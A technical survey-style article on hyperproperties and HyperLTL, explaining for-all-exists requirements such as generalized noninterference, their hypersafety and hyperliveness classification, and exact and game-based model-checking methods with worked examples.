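# Requirements that a matching run exists: for-all-exists hyperproperties and strategic hyperlogics for counterfactual agent specifications

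## Runs, sets of runs and the logic HyperLTL

Engineers usually specify a computer system by stating what each of its executions must look like, for example that every request gets an answer, or that the program sends no data over the network after reading a private file. A hyperproperty is a requirement on how a system's executions relate to one another. Most of the standard examples come from secrecy. The designers of an agent that receives a confidential message and then acts in public might require that whatever visible actions it takes could also have followed any other message. An onlooker then cannot deduce the message from the actions.

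In a simplified version of the case, there is one secret bit and the agent takes one action, A or B. Someone records an execution with secret 0 and action A. Whether the agent meets the requirement depends on what else it could have done. If its only other possible execution has secret 1 and action A, the onlooker learns nothing, but if that execution has secret 1 and action B, the action reveals the secret. The recorded execution is identical in both cases, so a more detailed recording would not show whether the agent meets the requirement.

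No test that checks executions one at a time can capture the requirement. An agent that ignores its secret and flips a coin between A and B meets the requirement, so the test must accept all four of its possible executions (secret 0 or 1, each with A or B). But then the test also accepts an agent that has only two of these executions, 0 with A and 1 with B, even though that agent's choice reveals its secret.

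### Trace properties and hyperproperties

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, built a general theory on this observation. They model an execution as an infinite sequence of states, or run (much of the literature says "trace" or "path"). They treat a program that stops as repeating its last state forever. A system is then a non-empty set T of runs.

A trace property P is a set of acceptable runs, and a system T satisfies it when T ⊆ P. A hyperproperty H is a set of acceptable systems, each a set of runs, and T satisfies it when T ∈ H. Every trace property P has an equivalent hyperproperty, the set of all subsets of P, but many hyperproperties correspond to no trace property. These include some performance requirements as well as secrecy requirements. For example, requiring the mean response time over all runs to be under a second is not a trace property, because whether one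 slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. It would be a trace property if the limit applied to the mean within each run.

The difference matters in refinement, where a developer starts from a loose description and removes runs until a concrete program remains. Removing runs never breaks a trace property, but it can break a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that freely chooses whether to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A program that always outputs the secret bit has only runs that the original system also had, yet it leaks the secret. Refinement is safe only for hyperproperties that are closed under subsets, meaning that if they hold for a system, they also hold for any system with a subset of its runs.

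### Hypersafety and hyperliveness

The theory of trace properties rests on the distinction between safety (something bad never happens, and any violation is already beyond repair after some finite prefix of the run) and liveness (something good can still happen, whatever has happened so far). Clarkson and Schneider extend this distinction to sets of runs. Their basic object is an observation M, a finite set of finite run prefixes, which is what a tester has after starting the system several times and stopping it each time. For a set of runs T, M ≤ T means that every prefix in M is the beginning of some run in T.

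- H is **hypersafety** if for every T outside H there is an observation M ≤ T such that every T′ with M ≤ T′ also lies outside H.
- H is **hyperliveness** if for every observation M there is some T′ in H with M ≤ T′.

A violation of a hypersafety property can therefore always be detected with finitely many finite tests, and no later test can undo it. No finite collection of tests can refute a hyperliveness property. Every hyperproperty is the intersection of a hypersafety property and a hyperliveness property, and the only hyperproperty that is both is the trivial one, which all systems satisfy.

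The agent's secrecy requirement is hyperliveness. Suppose a tester has seen secret 0 with action A and secret 1 with action B, a thousand times each. The system may still have runs that pair secret 0 with B and secret 1 with A, in which case it meets the requirement. The test record may justify suspicion, but it doesn't prove a violation. Proving one requires examining the system itself and establishing that a required run does not exist.

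By contrast, two prefixes are enough to refute the requirement that two runs with the same public input never show different public outputs. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement k-safety when k prefixes are always enough to refute it, so this one is 2-safety. Some hypersafety requirements have no such bound. One example is the rule that, for every k, a system that splits a secret into k shares must never output all k of them.

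"Noninterference", the usual name for the absence of leaks, covers both hypersafety and hyperliveness properties. The survey *Formalization of security* (2026) lists it as a typical case of hypersafety, which is right for versions that compare pairs of runs. Generalized noninterference, which requires every visible behaviour to be compatible with every sequence of secret inputs, is hyperliveness.

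### HyperLTL

Clarkson and Schneider offered no logic for writing hyperproperties down. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, supplied one by extending linear-time temporal logic (LTL), a standard language for trace properties. LTL starts from atomic propositions, facts that are true or false in each state of a run, and adds operators for time:

- X φ ("next"): φ holds one step later.
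- G φ ("always"): φ holds now and at every later step.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds now or at some later step.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.

G (request → F response) means that every request eventually gets a response. Only X and U are basic temporal operators. F φ abbreviates true U φ, and G φ abbreviates ¬F ¬φ. Some papers write X, G and F as ○, □ and ◇.

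An LTL formula describes one run and cannot refer to another. HyperLTL adds variables for runs, such as π and π′, and attaches one to every proposition, so a_π means that a holds on run π at the current step. The grammar of HyperLTL has two layers.

φ ::= ∃π. φ | ∀π. φ | ψ

ψ ::= a_π | ¬ψ | ψ ∧ ψ | X ψ | ψ U ψ

The layering forces all quantifiers to the front. For the meaning of a formula, fix a set T of runs, an assignment Π of runs to variables, and a step i, following the version of the rules in Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*:

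- a_π holds at i if a is true at step i of the run Π(π).
- ¬ψ holds if ψ does not, and ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂ holds if both parts do.
- X ψ holds at i if ψ holds at i + 1.
- ψ₁ U ψ₂ holds at i if there is a k ≥ i such that ψ₂ holds at k and ψ₁ holds at every j with i ≤ j < k.
- ∃π. φ holds if φ holds for at least one choice of a run in T as the value of π. ∀π. φ holds if φ holds for every such choice.

A system satisfies a formula if its set of runs does so at step 0, starting from the empty assignment. All the runs share one step counter i, so they advance in lockstep. This is restrictive because two runs of a concurrent program may do the same things at different speeds. Several newer logics relax this restriction. *The Complexity of Asynchronous HyperLTL* (Regaud and Zimmermann, 2026) reports that there is typically no algorithm for checking a given system against the full versions of these logics, though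 restricted versions remain checkable.

We can now write the agent's secrecy requirement in one line. Let s be the secret bit in the first state, and let a be true whenever the agent takes action A.

∀π. ∃π′. (s_π ↔ ¬s_π′) ∧ G (a_π ↔ a_π′)

The formula is true of a system when, for every run π of the system (∀π), the system also has a run π′ (∃π′) such that the secret bit is true on π exactly when it is false on π′ (s_π ↔ ¬s_π′), and (∧) at every step (G) action A occurs on π exactly when it occurs on π′ (a_π ↔ a_π′). No temporal operator applies to the part about s, so that part concerns only the first state. The run π′ is the witness run, and it can differ for each π because ∃ comes after ∀. If the quantifiers were swapped, a single π′ would need the opposite secret to every run in the system, including itself, so no system could satisfy the formula.

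Without its quantifiers, this formula is an ordinary LTL safety property, because any mismatch between the two runs would appear within a finite prefix. The whole formula, however, is a hyperliveness property. To distinguish the two classifications, Finkbeiner calls a formula "temporal safety" when only its quantifier-free body is a safety property.

Branching-time logics such as CTL\* had quantifiers over runs long before 2014, but they cannot compare runs because only one is ever in scope. Clarkson and colleagues illustrate this with the CTL\* formula AA φ, "for all paths, for all paths, φ". By the time φ is evaluated, the second path has replaced the first.

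### Observational determinism and self-composition

The simplest useful HyperLTL formulas have only universal quantifiers. With l for the public ("low") input and o for the public output, observational determinism is

∀π. ∀π′. (l_π ↔ l_π′) → G (o_π ↔ o_π′)

Any two runs that start with the same public input show the same public output forever, so the system looks deterministic to anyone who cannot see the secret ("high") inputs.

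Zdancewic and Myers (2003), in *Observational Determinism for Concurrent Program Security*, adopted this condition, which they credit to McLean and Roscoe, because they distrusted weaker conditions that require only that a matching run exists. Suppose a program runs three threads in parallel. One sets a public variable to true, another sets it to false, and the third copies a secret into it. Both final values are possible whatever the secret is, so a matching run always exists. But if the scheduler tends to run the copying thread last, the public variable usually ends up holding the secret. The program violates observational determinism. Because observational determinism is a hypersafety property, refinement preserves it, so a system that satisfies it will still do so under any choice of scheduler.

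However, it also rejects the coin-flipping agent, which leaks nothing. A specification that allows harmless randomness must either require only that a matching run exists, however unlikely that run is, or use probabilities, which HyperLTL lacks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) uses probabilities to define noninterference for AI agents that call a language model. Its definition reduces to a standard non-probabilistic one when the model's behaviour is deterministic.

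The formula's premise compares public inputs in the first state only, which suits a program that reads its input once. For systems that take input at every step, *Synthesizing Reactive Systems from Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2019) uses the premise that the inputs agree at every step. This makes the formula lax, because two runs whose inputs first differ at step 1,000 satisfy the formula even if their outputs differ before then. The same paper gives a stricter formula, which requires the outputs to agree up to and including the first step where the inputs differ.

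Universal formulas are attractive because existing tools for single runs can check them. In *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition* (2004), Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk proposed combining a program with a copy of itself in which every variable is renamed. The requirement that two runs never disagree then becomes a requirement on one run of the combined program. If the public variables equal their copies at the start, they must also equal them at the end. The procedure for HyperLTL is as follows.

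1. Build the product S × S of the system with itself. Its states are pairs of states, and its runs are exactly the pairs of runs of S.
2. Write a₁ and a₂ for the proposition a in the first and second copy. Replace a_π by a₁ and a_π′ by a₂, and drop the quantifiers. Observational determinism becomes (l₁ ↔ l₂) → G (o₁ ↔ o₂), an LTL formula.
3. Check with an LTL model checker that every run of S × S satisfies it. If one does not, its two halves are a pair of runs that exhibit the leak.

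A formula with k quantifiers needs a product of k copies of the system, so two copies of a system with 1,000 states yield a product with up to a million. Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020) point out in *Verifying Hyperliveness* that the problem still stays in the same complexity classes as LTL model checking (logarithmic space in the size of the system, polynomial space in the size of the formula).

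The method does not work when the formula contains an existential quantifier. For the secrecy formula, checking all runs of S × S would test every pair, including pairs with the same secret, which should not count. Checking that some run of S × S passes would show only that one good pair exists. For every first run, the formula requires a second run that forms a good pair with it, and an LTL check on the product does not express this.

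### Three questions about one formula

There are three standard questions about a HyperLTL formula: whether a given finite system satisfies it (model checking), whether any non-empty set of runs satisfies it (satisfiability), and whether a system can be built that satisfies it whatever the inputs (synthesis). For synthesis, Finkbeiner and colleagues divide the propositions into inputs, which the environment controls, and outputs. A strategy chooses each output based on the inputs so far. Its runs form a tree with one branch for every possible input sequence, and the formula is realizable if the set of all branches satisfies it for some strategy.

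A specification can be satisfiable but not realizable. Suppose an agent receives a secret bit h at every step, and its designers require observational determinism together with G (h_π ↔ X o_π) on every run, so that each secret bit appears in the output one step later. The conjunction is satisfiable because it holds for a set with a single run, on which h and o are always false. It is not realizable because the environment can supply the same public input with two different first secrets, and the outputs at the next step would have to be both equal and different. A satisfiability check finds this conflict only if the designers also require that two runs with equal public input and different first secrets exist.

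With that addition, satisfiability is a useful test of a specification before any system exists. *Checking Satisfiability of Hyperproperties using First-Order Logic* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) describes using it to find secrecy requirements that contradict functional ones and to check whether one policy implies another. Policy φ implies policy ψ exactly when φ ∧ ¬ψ is unsatisfiable.

Difficulty differs as well, and in an order that may surprise.

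| Question | Given | ∀∀ formulas | ∀∃ formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | a finite system and a formula | decidable, in the same classes as LTL | decidable, at higher cost |
| Satisfiability | a formula | decidable | undecidable in general |
| Synthesis | a formula, with inputs and outputs marked | undecidable in general | undecidable in general |

The satisfiability row goes back to *Deciding Hyperproperties* (2016), which proved the problem decidable as long as no existential quantifier follows a universal one, and undecidable for every fragment that contains the ∀∃ formulas. When a finite system is given, witness runs must come from that system. Satisfiability doesn't limit the search this way, and each new witness is itself a run for which the formula may require another witness, without end. If one asks only for a finite system that satisfies the formula, a computer can list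 all finite systems and model check them one by one. This finds a satisfying system if there is one and otherwise never stops.

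## Generalized noninterference and other requirements that a matching run exist

The most studied ∀∃ requirement is generalized noninterference (GNI). With h for the secret input, l for the public input and o for the public output, it reads

∀π. ∀π′. ∃π″. G (h_π″ ↔ h_π) ∧ G (l_π″ ↔ l_π′) ∧ G (o_π″ ↔ o_π′)

For any two runs π and π′ of the system, there must be a run π″ with the secret inputs of π and the visible behaviour of π′. An outside observer of π′ therefore can't rule out any sequence of secret inputs that occurs in some run of the system. Coenen and colleagues leave out the condition on l, which makes no difference for a system without public inputs but gives a weaker requirement for other systems.

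The idea goes back to McCullough's *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988) and a paper McCullough published the year before, which McLean discusses in *Security Models and Information Flow*. In 1982, Goguen and Meseguer had defined noninterference for deterministic systems as the requirement that deleting the commands of users with access to secrets not change what other users see. McCullough wanted a version for nondeterministic systems. It requires that, for any run and any insertion or deletion of secret inputs, the system have a run with the altered inputs that otherwise differs from the original at most in its secret outputs.

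The formula above follows a slightly weaker version from McLean's *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (1994). McCullough had also required that the secret outputs change only after the secret inputs change.

### Why plain noninterference is too strict

In the HyperLTL literature, plain noninterference usually means observational determinism for systems that take input at every step. Any visible difference between two runs with the same public inputs counts as a leak, even if the secret did not cause it.

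Macedo and Pacheco (2025), in *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models*, show the effect in a model of conference reviewing. The onlooker is one of the reviewers. The papers assigned to that reviewer, with their reviews and decisions, are public, and all other papers are secret. If the editor always follows the most favourable recommendation that a paper received, both plain noninterference and GNI hold. If the editor may follow any of the paper's recommendations, plain noninterference fails. In the counterexample, a paper has one "accept" and one "major revision", and the editor decides differently in two runs. Nothing secret affected that decision, and GNI still holds. GNI fails once the editor may also draw on recommendations for other papers, for example to keep to a quota, because secret reviews then limit the possible decisions.

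Plain noninterference does not imply GNI. Finkbeiner, Hahn and Hans (2018), in *MGHyper*, built a tool that searches for sets of runs satisfying one formula and violating another, and found that none of three versions of observational determinism implies GNI. For example, suppose a system has only two runs, one where h, l and o are all 0 and one where they are all 1. Plain noninterference holds because it only constrains pairs of runs with the same public input, and these two differ. GNI fails because no run combines secret 1 with public input 0, so an onlooker can infer the secret from the public input.

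The implication does hold for systems that accept every combination of secret and public inputs. Given π and π′, such a system has a run with the secret inputs of π and the public inputs of π′. Plain noninterference forces this run's outputs to equal those of π′, so the run is the required witness.

### Four runs, then three

For example, a one-step program might read a secret bit h, freely pick a bit b that nobody outside can see, and output o = h xor b, which is 1 exactly when h and b differ. This program has four runs, one for each combination of h and b.

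| h | b | o |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Plain noninterference fails because, with no public input, it requires the same output on every run. GNI holds because, for any secret h from π and any output o from π′, the run with b = h xor o has both. This depends on b staying hidden, since anyone who sees b and o can compute h.

Now suppose a developer resolves part of the free choice by making the program always pick b = 0 when h = 1. This removes the run with h = 1, b = 1 and o = 0 and leaves the other three unchanged. GNI now fails because, for a π with h = 1 and a π′ with o = 0, no remaining run has both values. An observer who sees output 0 knows that the secret is 0, even though every run of the new program was also a run of the old one.

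The refinement problem is that removing runs from a system can break a ∀∃ requirement, because a removed run may have been the only match for a run that remains. Removing runs can't break a ∀∀ requirement, because every pair of runs in the smaller system was already a pair in the larger one.

Some deletions preserve GNI. If the developer makes b always equal to h, two runs remain, the output is always 0, and GNI holds. GNI also holds for any single run on its own, since that run is its own witness. So a proof that a design satisfies GNI does not show whether an implementation with fewer runs satisfies it.

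The problem arises because nondeterminism has two different uses. In most designs, a free choice means that the developer may pick whichever option is convenient. In the xor program, b has to remain a free choice while the program runs, because uncertainty about b protects the secret. A set of runs does not record which use the designer intended. McLean notes that removing a possible output can create an information channel where there was none. Lamport and Schneider (2021), in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, work out mathematical conditions under which a refinement preserves a ∀∃ requirement. Without an argument that the requirement is preserved, someone has to check it again after each refinement.

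Connecting systems can also break GNI. McLean proves that if two systems satisfy GNI and the output of one becomes the input of the other, the combined system satisfies it as well. This is not guaranteed when the second system also feeds its output back into the first. McCullough abandoned GNI for a stronger condition, restrictiveness, because GNI does not carry over to systems connected in arbitrary ways.

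### Why GNI is hyperliveness, and why some ∀∃ formulas are not

Putting the missing run back undoes the deletion in the xor program. Any finite set of observations can be repaired in the same way, which is why GNI is a hyperliveness property. Coenen and colleagues give the idea in one sentence.

1. Start from any observation M and extend each of its prefixes to an infinite run in any way, for instance by repeating its last state forever. If M is empty, take any single run. Call the resulting finite set T₀.
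2. List the sequences of secret inputs that occur in T₀, and separately list the sequences of visible behaviour. For every pairing of an entry from one list with an entry from the other, add a run that has both. Call the enlarged set T′.
3. The added runs contain no secret sequence and no visible sequence that was not already on the lists. Whatever π and π′ we now choose from T′, the combination that GNI requires is one of the pairings, so T′ contains it.

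Hence M ≤ T′ and T′ satisfies GNI. If T₀ has n runs, adding at most n² runs is enough, and one round suffices because the added runs do not require any further ones. The set T′ need not resemble any program the tester has in mind, because the definition of hyperliveness requires only that some set of runs extend the observation and meet the requirement.

More generally, many secrecy requirements are met exactly when a set of runs is closed under some operation that builds new runs from old ones. Clarkson and Schneider prove that all of these requirements are hyperliveness, because one can extend any observation to its closure.

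It is tempting to shorten this to "∀∃ means hyperliveness", but that is wrong. In the formula

∀π. ∃π′. G a_π

the variable π′ has nothing to do. The formula means that a holds at every step of every run, which is an ordinary safety requirement. One prefix in which a is false refutes it for good, and deleting runs never breaks it.

A formula can also use its witness and still not be hyperliveness. Take

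∀π. ∃π′. (h_π ↔ ¬h_π′) ∧ G a_π

Again, a prefix in which a is false cannot be repaired by extending it or adding runs, so the formula is not hyperliveness. It is not hypersafety either. A system with a single run on which a always holds violates the formula because that run has no partner, but adding a run with the opposite secret, on which a also always holds, repairs the violation. A formula with only a universal quantifier can still be hyperliveness, as ∀π. F a_π is, because it is a liveness requirement. The class of a formula therefore depends on what its body requires of each run, not only on its quantifiers.

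### Relatives of GNI

Lamport and Schneider call a hyperproperty finitary if a formula with finitely many quantifiers over runs can define it. Every published example they found fits the pattern "for all runs that stand in relation K, there are runs that stand in relation L to them". The members of this family differ in what the witness must copy and what it must change. To keep the formulas short, write π =_L π′ when two runs agree on all public inputs and outputs at every step, π =_HI π′ when they agree on all secret inputs, and π =_H π′ when they agree on all secret inputs and outputs. GNI then becomes

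∀π. ∀π′. ∃π″. π″ =_HI π ∧ π″ =_L π′

**Noninference** requires that every visible behaviour could have arisen with no secret input. Let λ be true at a step when the secret input is blank.

∀π. ∃π′. G λ_π′ ∧ π′ =_L π

This version blanks only the inputs, as Finkbeiner and colleagues do. According to McLean, O'Halloran's original also blanks the secret outputs. McLean calls the version that blanks only the inputs generalized noninference. It lets the holder of the secret plausibly claim to have received nothing, but an observer can still learn something about the secret. Suppose a program may output either 0 or 1 when it has received no message, and otherwise outputs the one-bit message itself. Noninference holds, because either output can occur without a message. GNI fails, because message 1 never occurs with output 0. An observer who sees 0 can't tell whether there was a message, but knows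 that if there was one, it was 0.

GNI implies noninference, the version with blank inputs, whenever the system has a run on which the secret input is always blank, since that run can serve as π in the GNI formula. The xor program satisfies GNI, but it violates noninference because it always receives a secret.

**Opacity** hides whether a particular event s took place, such as the arrival of a certain message.

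∀π. ∃π′. (F s_π → ¬F s_π′) ∧ π′ =_L π

If s occurs on a run, some run without s looks the same to the onlooker. This hides only the occurrence of s, so when s does not occur, the onlooker may be certain of that. Deniability is a similar idea from the point of view of whoever keeps the secret.

Coenen and colleagues describe a close variant in which every run must have a partner with the same observations and a different secret value. This is much weaker than GNI when the secret has many possible values. For example, a program that reads a secret digit and reveals whether it is at least 5 violates GNI but satisfies the variant, because four other digits would have given the same output. For a single secret bit, the variant can be stricter than GNI. If the bit is 0 on every run, GNI holds trivially, but the variant fails because no run has a partner with a different value.

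**Separability** extends the protection to secret outputs.

∀π. ∀π′. ∃π″. π″ =_H π ∧ π″ =_L π′

GNI does not protect secrets that a program computes from public inputs. McLean gives the example of a program that turns public seeds into cryptographic keys. Since it has no secret input, it could repeat every key on a public channel without violating GNI. Separability rules that out by requiring all secret inputs and outputs to be independent of all public ones.

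Under separability, public events may no longer influence secret ones, so a confidential log of public activity violates it. Halpern and Petride's *Expressing Security Properties Using Selective Interleaving Functions* gives a small example with four runs. The public output repeats the public input, and the secret output is the xor of the secret and public inputs. GNI holds because nothing secret reaches the public side, but separability fails because the secret output depends on the public input. Requiring GNI in both directions, with secret and public swapped for the second, is still weaker than requiring separability. By McLean's ordering, separability implies GNI, and it also implies O'Halloran's noninference in any system with a run on which everything is blank. Neither GNI nor O'Halloran's noninference implies the other.

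All these requirements quantify over the inputs secret users supply. Wittbold and Johnson's nondeducibility on strategies instead requires a matching run under each strategy a secret user might follow. HyperLTL has no quantifier over strategies.

**Robust cleanness** concerns software doping rather than secrecy. In software doping, a manufacturer builds hidden behaviour into a product. Coenen and colleagues express robust cleanness using a distance d between values and two thresholds, κ_i for inputs and κ_o for outputs.

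∀π. ∀π′. ∃π″. G (i_π″ = i_π′) ∧ (d(o_π, o_π″) ≤ κ_o W d(i_π, i_π″) > κ_i)

The operator W ("weak until") means that its left side holds until its right side does, or forever if the right side never does. So for any runs π and π′, the system must have a run with the inputs of π′ whose outputs stay close to the outputs of π, at least until the inputs of π and π′ are no longer close.

An engine controller might be clean at the exact speeds of the official test and dirty at slightly different speeds. If π is a dirty run and π′ is the test, the formula requires a run at test speeds with emissions close to those of π. No such run exists, so the check fails. The existential quantifier lets a controller with some harmless variation of its own pass. Robust cleanness adds tolerance to this family of requirements, since the outputs of the witness need only be near those of another run.

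**Refinement** can be a ∀∃ requirement, and Beutner and Finkbeiner (2022), in *Prophecy Variables for Hyperproperty Verification*, list it among the properties that need this quantifier alternation. One system can contain an implementation and its specification side by side, with a label c, which is not part of the visible behaviour, marking the implementation's runs in their first state.

∀π. ∃π′. c_π → (¬c_π′ ∧ π′ =_L π)

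Every run of the implementation must look like some run of the specification. The two quantifiers range over different sets, so deleting runs of the implementation never breaks the formula, but deleting runs of the specification can. In GNI both quantifiers range over the same set, so a developer who deletes a run removes both a run that needs a match and a possible match for other runs.

### Witnesses that almost never occur

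GNI requires a witness run to exist, however improbable that run is. Suppose the xor program picks b = 1 only once in a thousand runs. All four runs are still possible, so GNI still holds. But the output now equals the secret 999 times out of 1,000. If both secrets were equally likely beforehand, an onlooker who sees output 1 can be 99.9 per cent sure that the secret is 1.

McLean made this objection in 1990 with a system that, on a public user's command, prints either an earlier secret input or a random string of characters. Any string that appears could have been random, so the system satisfies GNI, but McLean calls it "clearly not secure". In *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*, Halpern and O'Neill describe a system in which Alice sees the string Bob types unless, with a tiny probability ε, a cosmic ray garbles it. Alice can't rule out that Bob typed a different string from the one she sees,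 but she has almost no reason to believe he did.

They respond by strengthening the definition. Possibilistic secrecy requires that every secret have a probability above zero whatever Alice has seen, while probabilistic secrecy requires that each secret's probability not depend on what she has seen. The xor program meets the stronger condition only if b is a fair coin, because only then is each output equally likely under both secrets.

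This definition needs probabilities that often nobody knows. Halpern and O'Neill point out that how likely Bob is to type each string may depend on who Bob is, since a teenager and an adult are unlikely to share a distribution. They leave such choices without probabilities, assign probabilities only to what happens afterwards, and require secrecy under every distribution consistent with those probabilities. The xor program meets this requirement when b is fair, since the secret is then safe however likely h = 1 is.

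It works less well when the uncertain part is the system's own behaviour. A scheduler may have no known probability distribution, and Clarkson and Schneider give unknown probabilities as one reason for modelling choices as nondeterministic. McLean does not argue for using possibilistic models, but says they are popular because they are simpler than probabilistic ones.

Zdancewic and Myers adopted observational determinism because of the same worry. It needs no probabilities, but it rejects even the xor program with a fair coin.

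GNI is more convincing as a minimum requirement than as a guarantee of secrecy. If it fails, some observation rules out a secret with certainty, whatever the probabilities of the system's runs. If it holds, no observation can do this, but an observer may still be able to guess the secret almost every time. Preventing such guesses takes more than rearranging ∀ and ∃. As Lamport and Schneider point out, requirements about probability need a measure on the set of runs, so they fall outside the finitary class and need logics with probability operators.

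## Checking "for every run there is a run" exactly and as a game

Self-composition can't check GNI, because it never searches for a witness run. Two main methods add that search. The exact method gives the right answer for every finite system, but it may have to build an exponentially large automaton. The game method should scale better in theory, but it sometimes fails to prove a requirement that the system meets.

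The simplest case is ∀π. ∃π′. ψ, where ψ has no quantifiers. GNI has a second ∀, which only adds one more copy of the system.

### Complementing the automaton

The formula ∃π′. ψ means the same as ¬∀π′. ¬ψ. A system S therefore violates ∀π. ∃π′. ψ exactly when it has a run π for which ψ is false for every π′. The exact method searches for such a π.

It uses Büchi automata, which are finite automata that read infinite sequences. A Büchi automaton may have several transitions for the same input. It accepts a sequence if at least one path through its states, following that sequence, visits an accepting state infinitely often. Finkbeiner gives the general procedure, which for one ∀ and one ∃ comes to this:

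1. Translate ψ into a Büchi automaton A that reads two runs side by side, one pair of labels per step, and accepts the pairs that satisfy ψ.
2. Combine A with S to eliminate π′. Each state of the new automaton B is a pair (s, q) of a state of S and a state of A. On reading the next label x of π, B can move to any (s′, q′) such that S has a transition from s to s′ and A has one from q to q′ on the pair (x, label of s). The labels of π′ now come from S, so B reads only π. It accepts π exactly when S has a witness run for π.
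3. Complement B, which means building an automaton that accepts exactly the sequences B rejects. These are the sequences without a witness.
4. Combine the complement with S and check whether the result accepts anything. If it does, S has a run without a witness and violates the formula. If not, S satisfies it.

Take a system with two states, one where a is true and one where it is false. It can start in either state and move to either state at every step, so it produces every possible sequence of a. The formula

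∀π. ∃π′. G (a_π′ ↔ X a_π)

requires a witness that is always one step ahead of π. The automaton A only has to remember the latest value of a on π′ and compare it with the next value on π. B no longer reads π′, so at each step it has two kinds of transition, one that is right if a comes next on π and one that is right if it doesn't. For every π, some path makes the right choice each time. B therefore accepts every sequence, its complement accepts none, and the system satisfies the formula.

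The exponential growth comes from step 3. B accepts a sequence if at least one of its paths is good, so the complement must check that every path fails. To follow all the paths at once, each state of the complement records a set of states of B, along with some bookkeeping about accepting states. A set of n states has 2ⁿ subsets. If S has 10 states and A has 3, B can have 30, which gives about a billion subsets. The same sequence can have both good and bad paths, so swapping B's accepting and non-accepting states would avoid this growth but give the wrong answer.

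A program can save memory by generating the complement one state at a time. Each state takes memory polynomial in the size of S, but it can take memory exponential in the length of the formula, because A can be exponentially larger than ψ. No algorithm can do fundamentally better, since checking formulas of this kind is PSPACE-complete in the size of the system and EXPSPACE-complete in the length of the formula. Clarkson and colleagues give the worst-case running time of their algorithm as exponential in the number of states and doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

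Each further alternation of quantifiers requires another complementation, and the previous one may already have enlarged the automaton. With k alternations, the memory needed grows as a tower of k exponentials in the length of the formula and k − 1 in the size of the system. A ∀∃∀ formula can thus take exponential memory in the size of the system. Clarkson and colleagues prove the lower bound for the formula using only a two-state system that produces every sequence of values of a, so keeping the system small does not help much. *HyperLTL Satisfiability Is Highly Undecidable, HyperCTL\* is Even Harder* (2023) reports a similar result for HyperCTL\*, which extends HyperLTL by allowing quantifiers inside temporal operators. Even for a fixed system, HyperCTL\* model checking is complete for TOWER, the class of problems solvable in time bounded by a tower of exponentials whose height grows with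 the input.

Loops in the system cause much of this complexity. According to Finkbeiner, if the system is a tree that stops branching after finitely many steps, checking takes only logarithmic space, whatever the quantifiers. Such a tree has no more runs than leaves, so a program can try them all. If the system has no loops but its branches can rejoin, checking ∀∃ formulas is coNP-complete.

Clarkson and colleagues built a first prototype for formulas with at most one quantifier alternation. It checked GNI and noninference on systems of up to 10 states in about 10 seconds or less, but they did not expect it to handle systems with 1,000 states.

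### A game between two players

Coenen and colleagues called complementation "completely impractical for realistic systems" and instead proposed a game between a refuter and a verifier. The refuter builds π step by step by moving through a copy of the system. The verifier answers each move in a second copy, which builds π′, and tries to make the pair satisfy ψ.

In their version, the verifier's strategy is a finite-state machine that supplies the inputs of the second copy. Beutner and Finkbeiner, in their paper on prophecy variables, recast the game as a parity game, a standard type of infinite game on a finite graph:

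- A position (s, s′, q, t) consists of the current state s of the first copy, the current state s′ of the second, the current state q of an automaton that tracks ψ, and a marker t for whose turn it is.
- At the start, the refuter picks an initial state for the first copy, then the verifier picks one for the second. The automaton is in its own initial state.
- In each round, the refuter moves s to one of its successors in the system. At the same time the automaton reads the labels that s and s′ had before the move, and q changes accordingly. The verifier then moves s′ to one of its successors.
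- Every automaton state has a number. The verifier wins an infinite play if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even.

Here the tracking automaton must be deterministic, with exactly one transition for each input, so that the moves so far determine q. With the numbers, deterministic automata can express every LTL formula. For F a, states before the first a have number 1 and states after it have number 0, so the verifier wins exactly when a eventually occurs. For a safety formula, any violation leads to a state with number 1 that the automaton never leaves, and all other states have number 0, so the verifier wins exactly when no violation ever occurs.

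In the game for GNI, the refuter moves two copies and the verifier one.

### Why a winning strategy proves the property

Suppose the verifier has a winning strategy σ. Take any run π = s₀, s₁, s₂, … of the system, and let the refuter play its states in order. The verifier answers using σ with states s′₀, s′₁, s′₂, …. Every answer is a legal move in the second copy, so the answers form a run π′ of the system. Since σ is winning, the verifier wins this play, so the automaton accepts the pair (π, π′) and the pair satisfies ψ. Since π was arbitrary, the system satisfies ∀π. ∃π′. ψ.

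A winning strategy gives more than the formula requires. If two runs agree for their first i steps, σ gives them witnesses that also agree for their first i steps, because its choices up to that point depend only on those steps. In HyperLTL, the choice of π′ may depend on the whole of π. The logic HyperATL\*, which quantifies over strategies, can express the stronger requirement.

### A property that holds in a game that is lost

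The two-state system satisfies the one-step-ahead formula, but the verifier loses the game. The formula holds because the system produces every sequence, so deleting the first step of any π gives a suitable witness π′. In the first round of the game, the verifier must choose whether a is true on π′, and the choice is right only if it matches the refuter's next move. The refuter sees the choice and does the opposite, and that single mismatch violates the formula.

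The exact method succeeds here because B accepts a sequence if any of its paths over that sequence is accepting. In the game, the verifier has to choose one path step by step, without seeing the rest of the sequence. It can therefore lose even when the property holds, so the game method alone cannot show that a property fails.

In this example the problem comes from the formula, which explicitly mentions the next step, but it can also come from the system. In the xor program, which outputs o = h xor b, all the choices happen in a single step. The refuter picks a secret h for π and an output o for π′, the verifier answers with b = h xor o, and the game proves GNI. Beutner and Finkbeiner give a small program that first chooses, in effect, whether its output will equal the secret or differ from it, and reads the secret one step later. This program also satisfies GNI, but the verifier has to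 choose b before it sees h or o, so it loses. The game fails here because of when the hidden choice is made, even though an observer learns no more from this program than from the xor program.

### Looking ahead

One remedy is to let the verifier see the refuter's next k moves before each of its own. Coenen and colleagues build this into their strategy search by having the strategy read the first k inputs before it starts. With k = 1, the verifier wins the one-step-ahead game by copying what it sees.

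Lookahead makes the game larger, because each position must also record the next k inputs. A system with 10 input bits has 1,024 possible inputs per step, so a lookahead of three steps multiplies the number of positions by up to about a billion.

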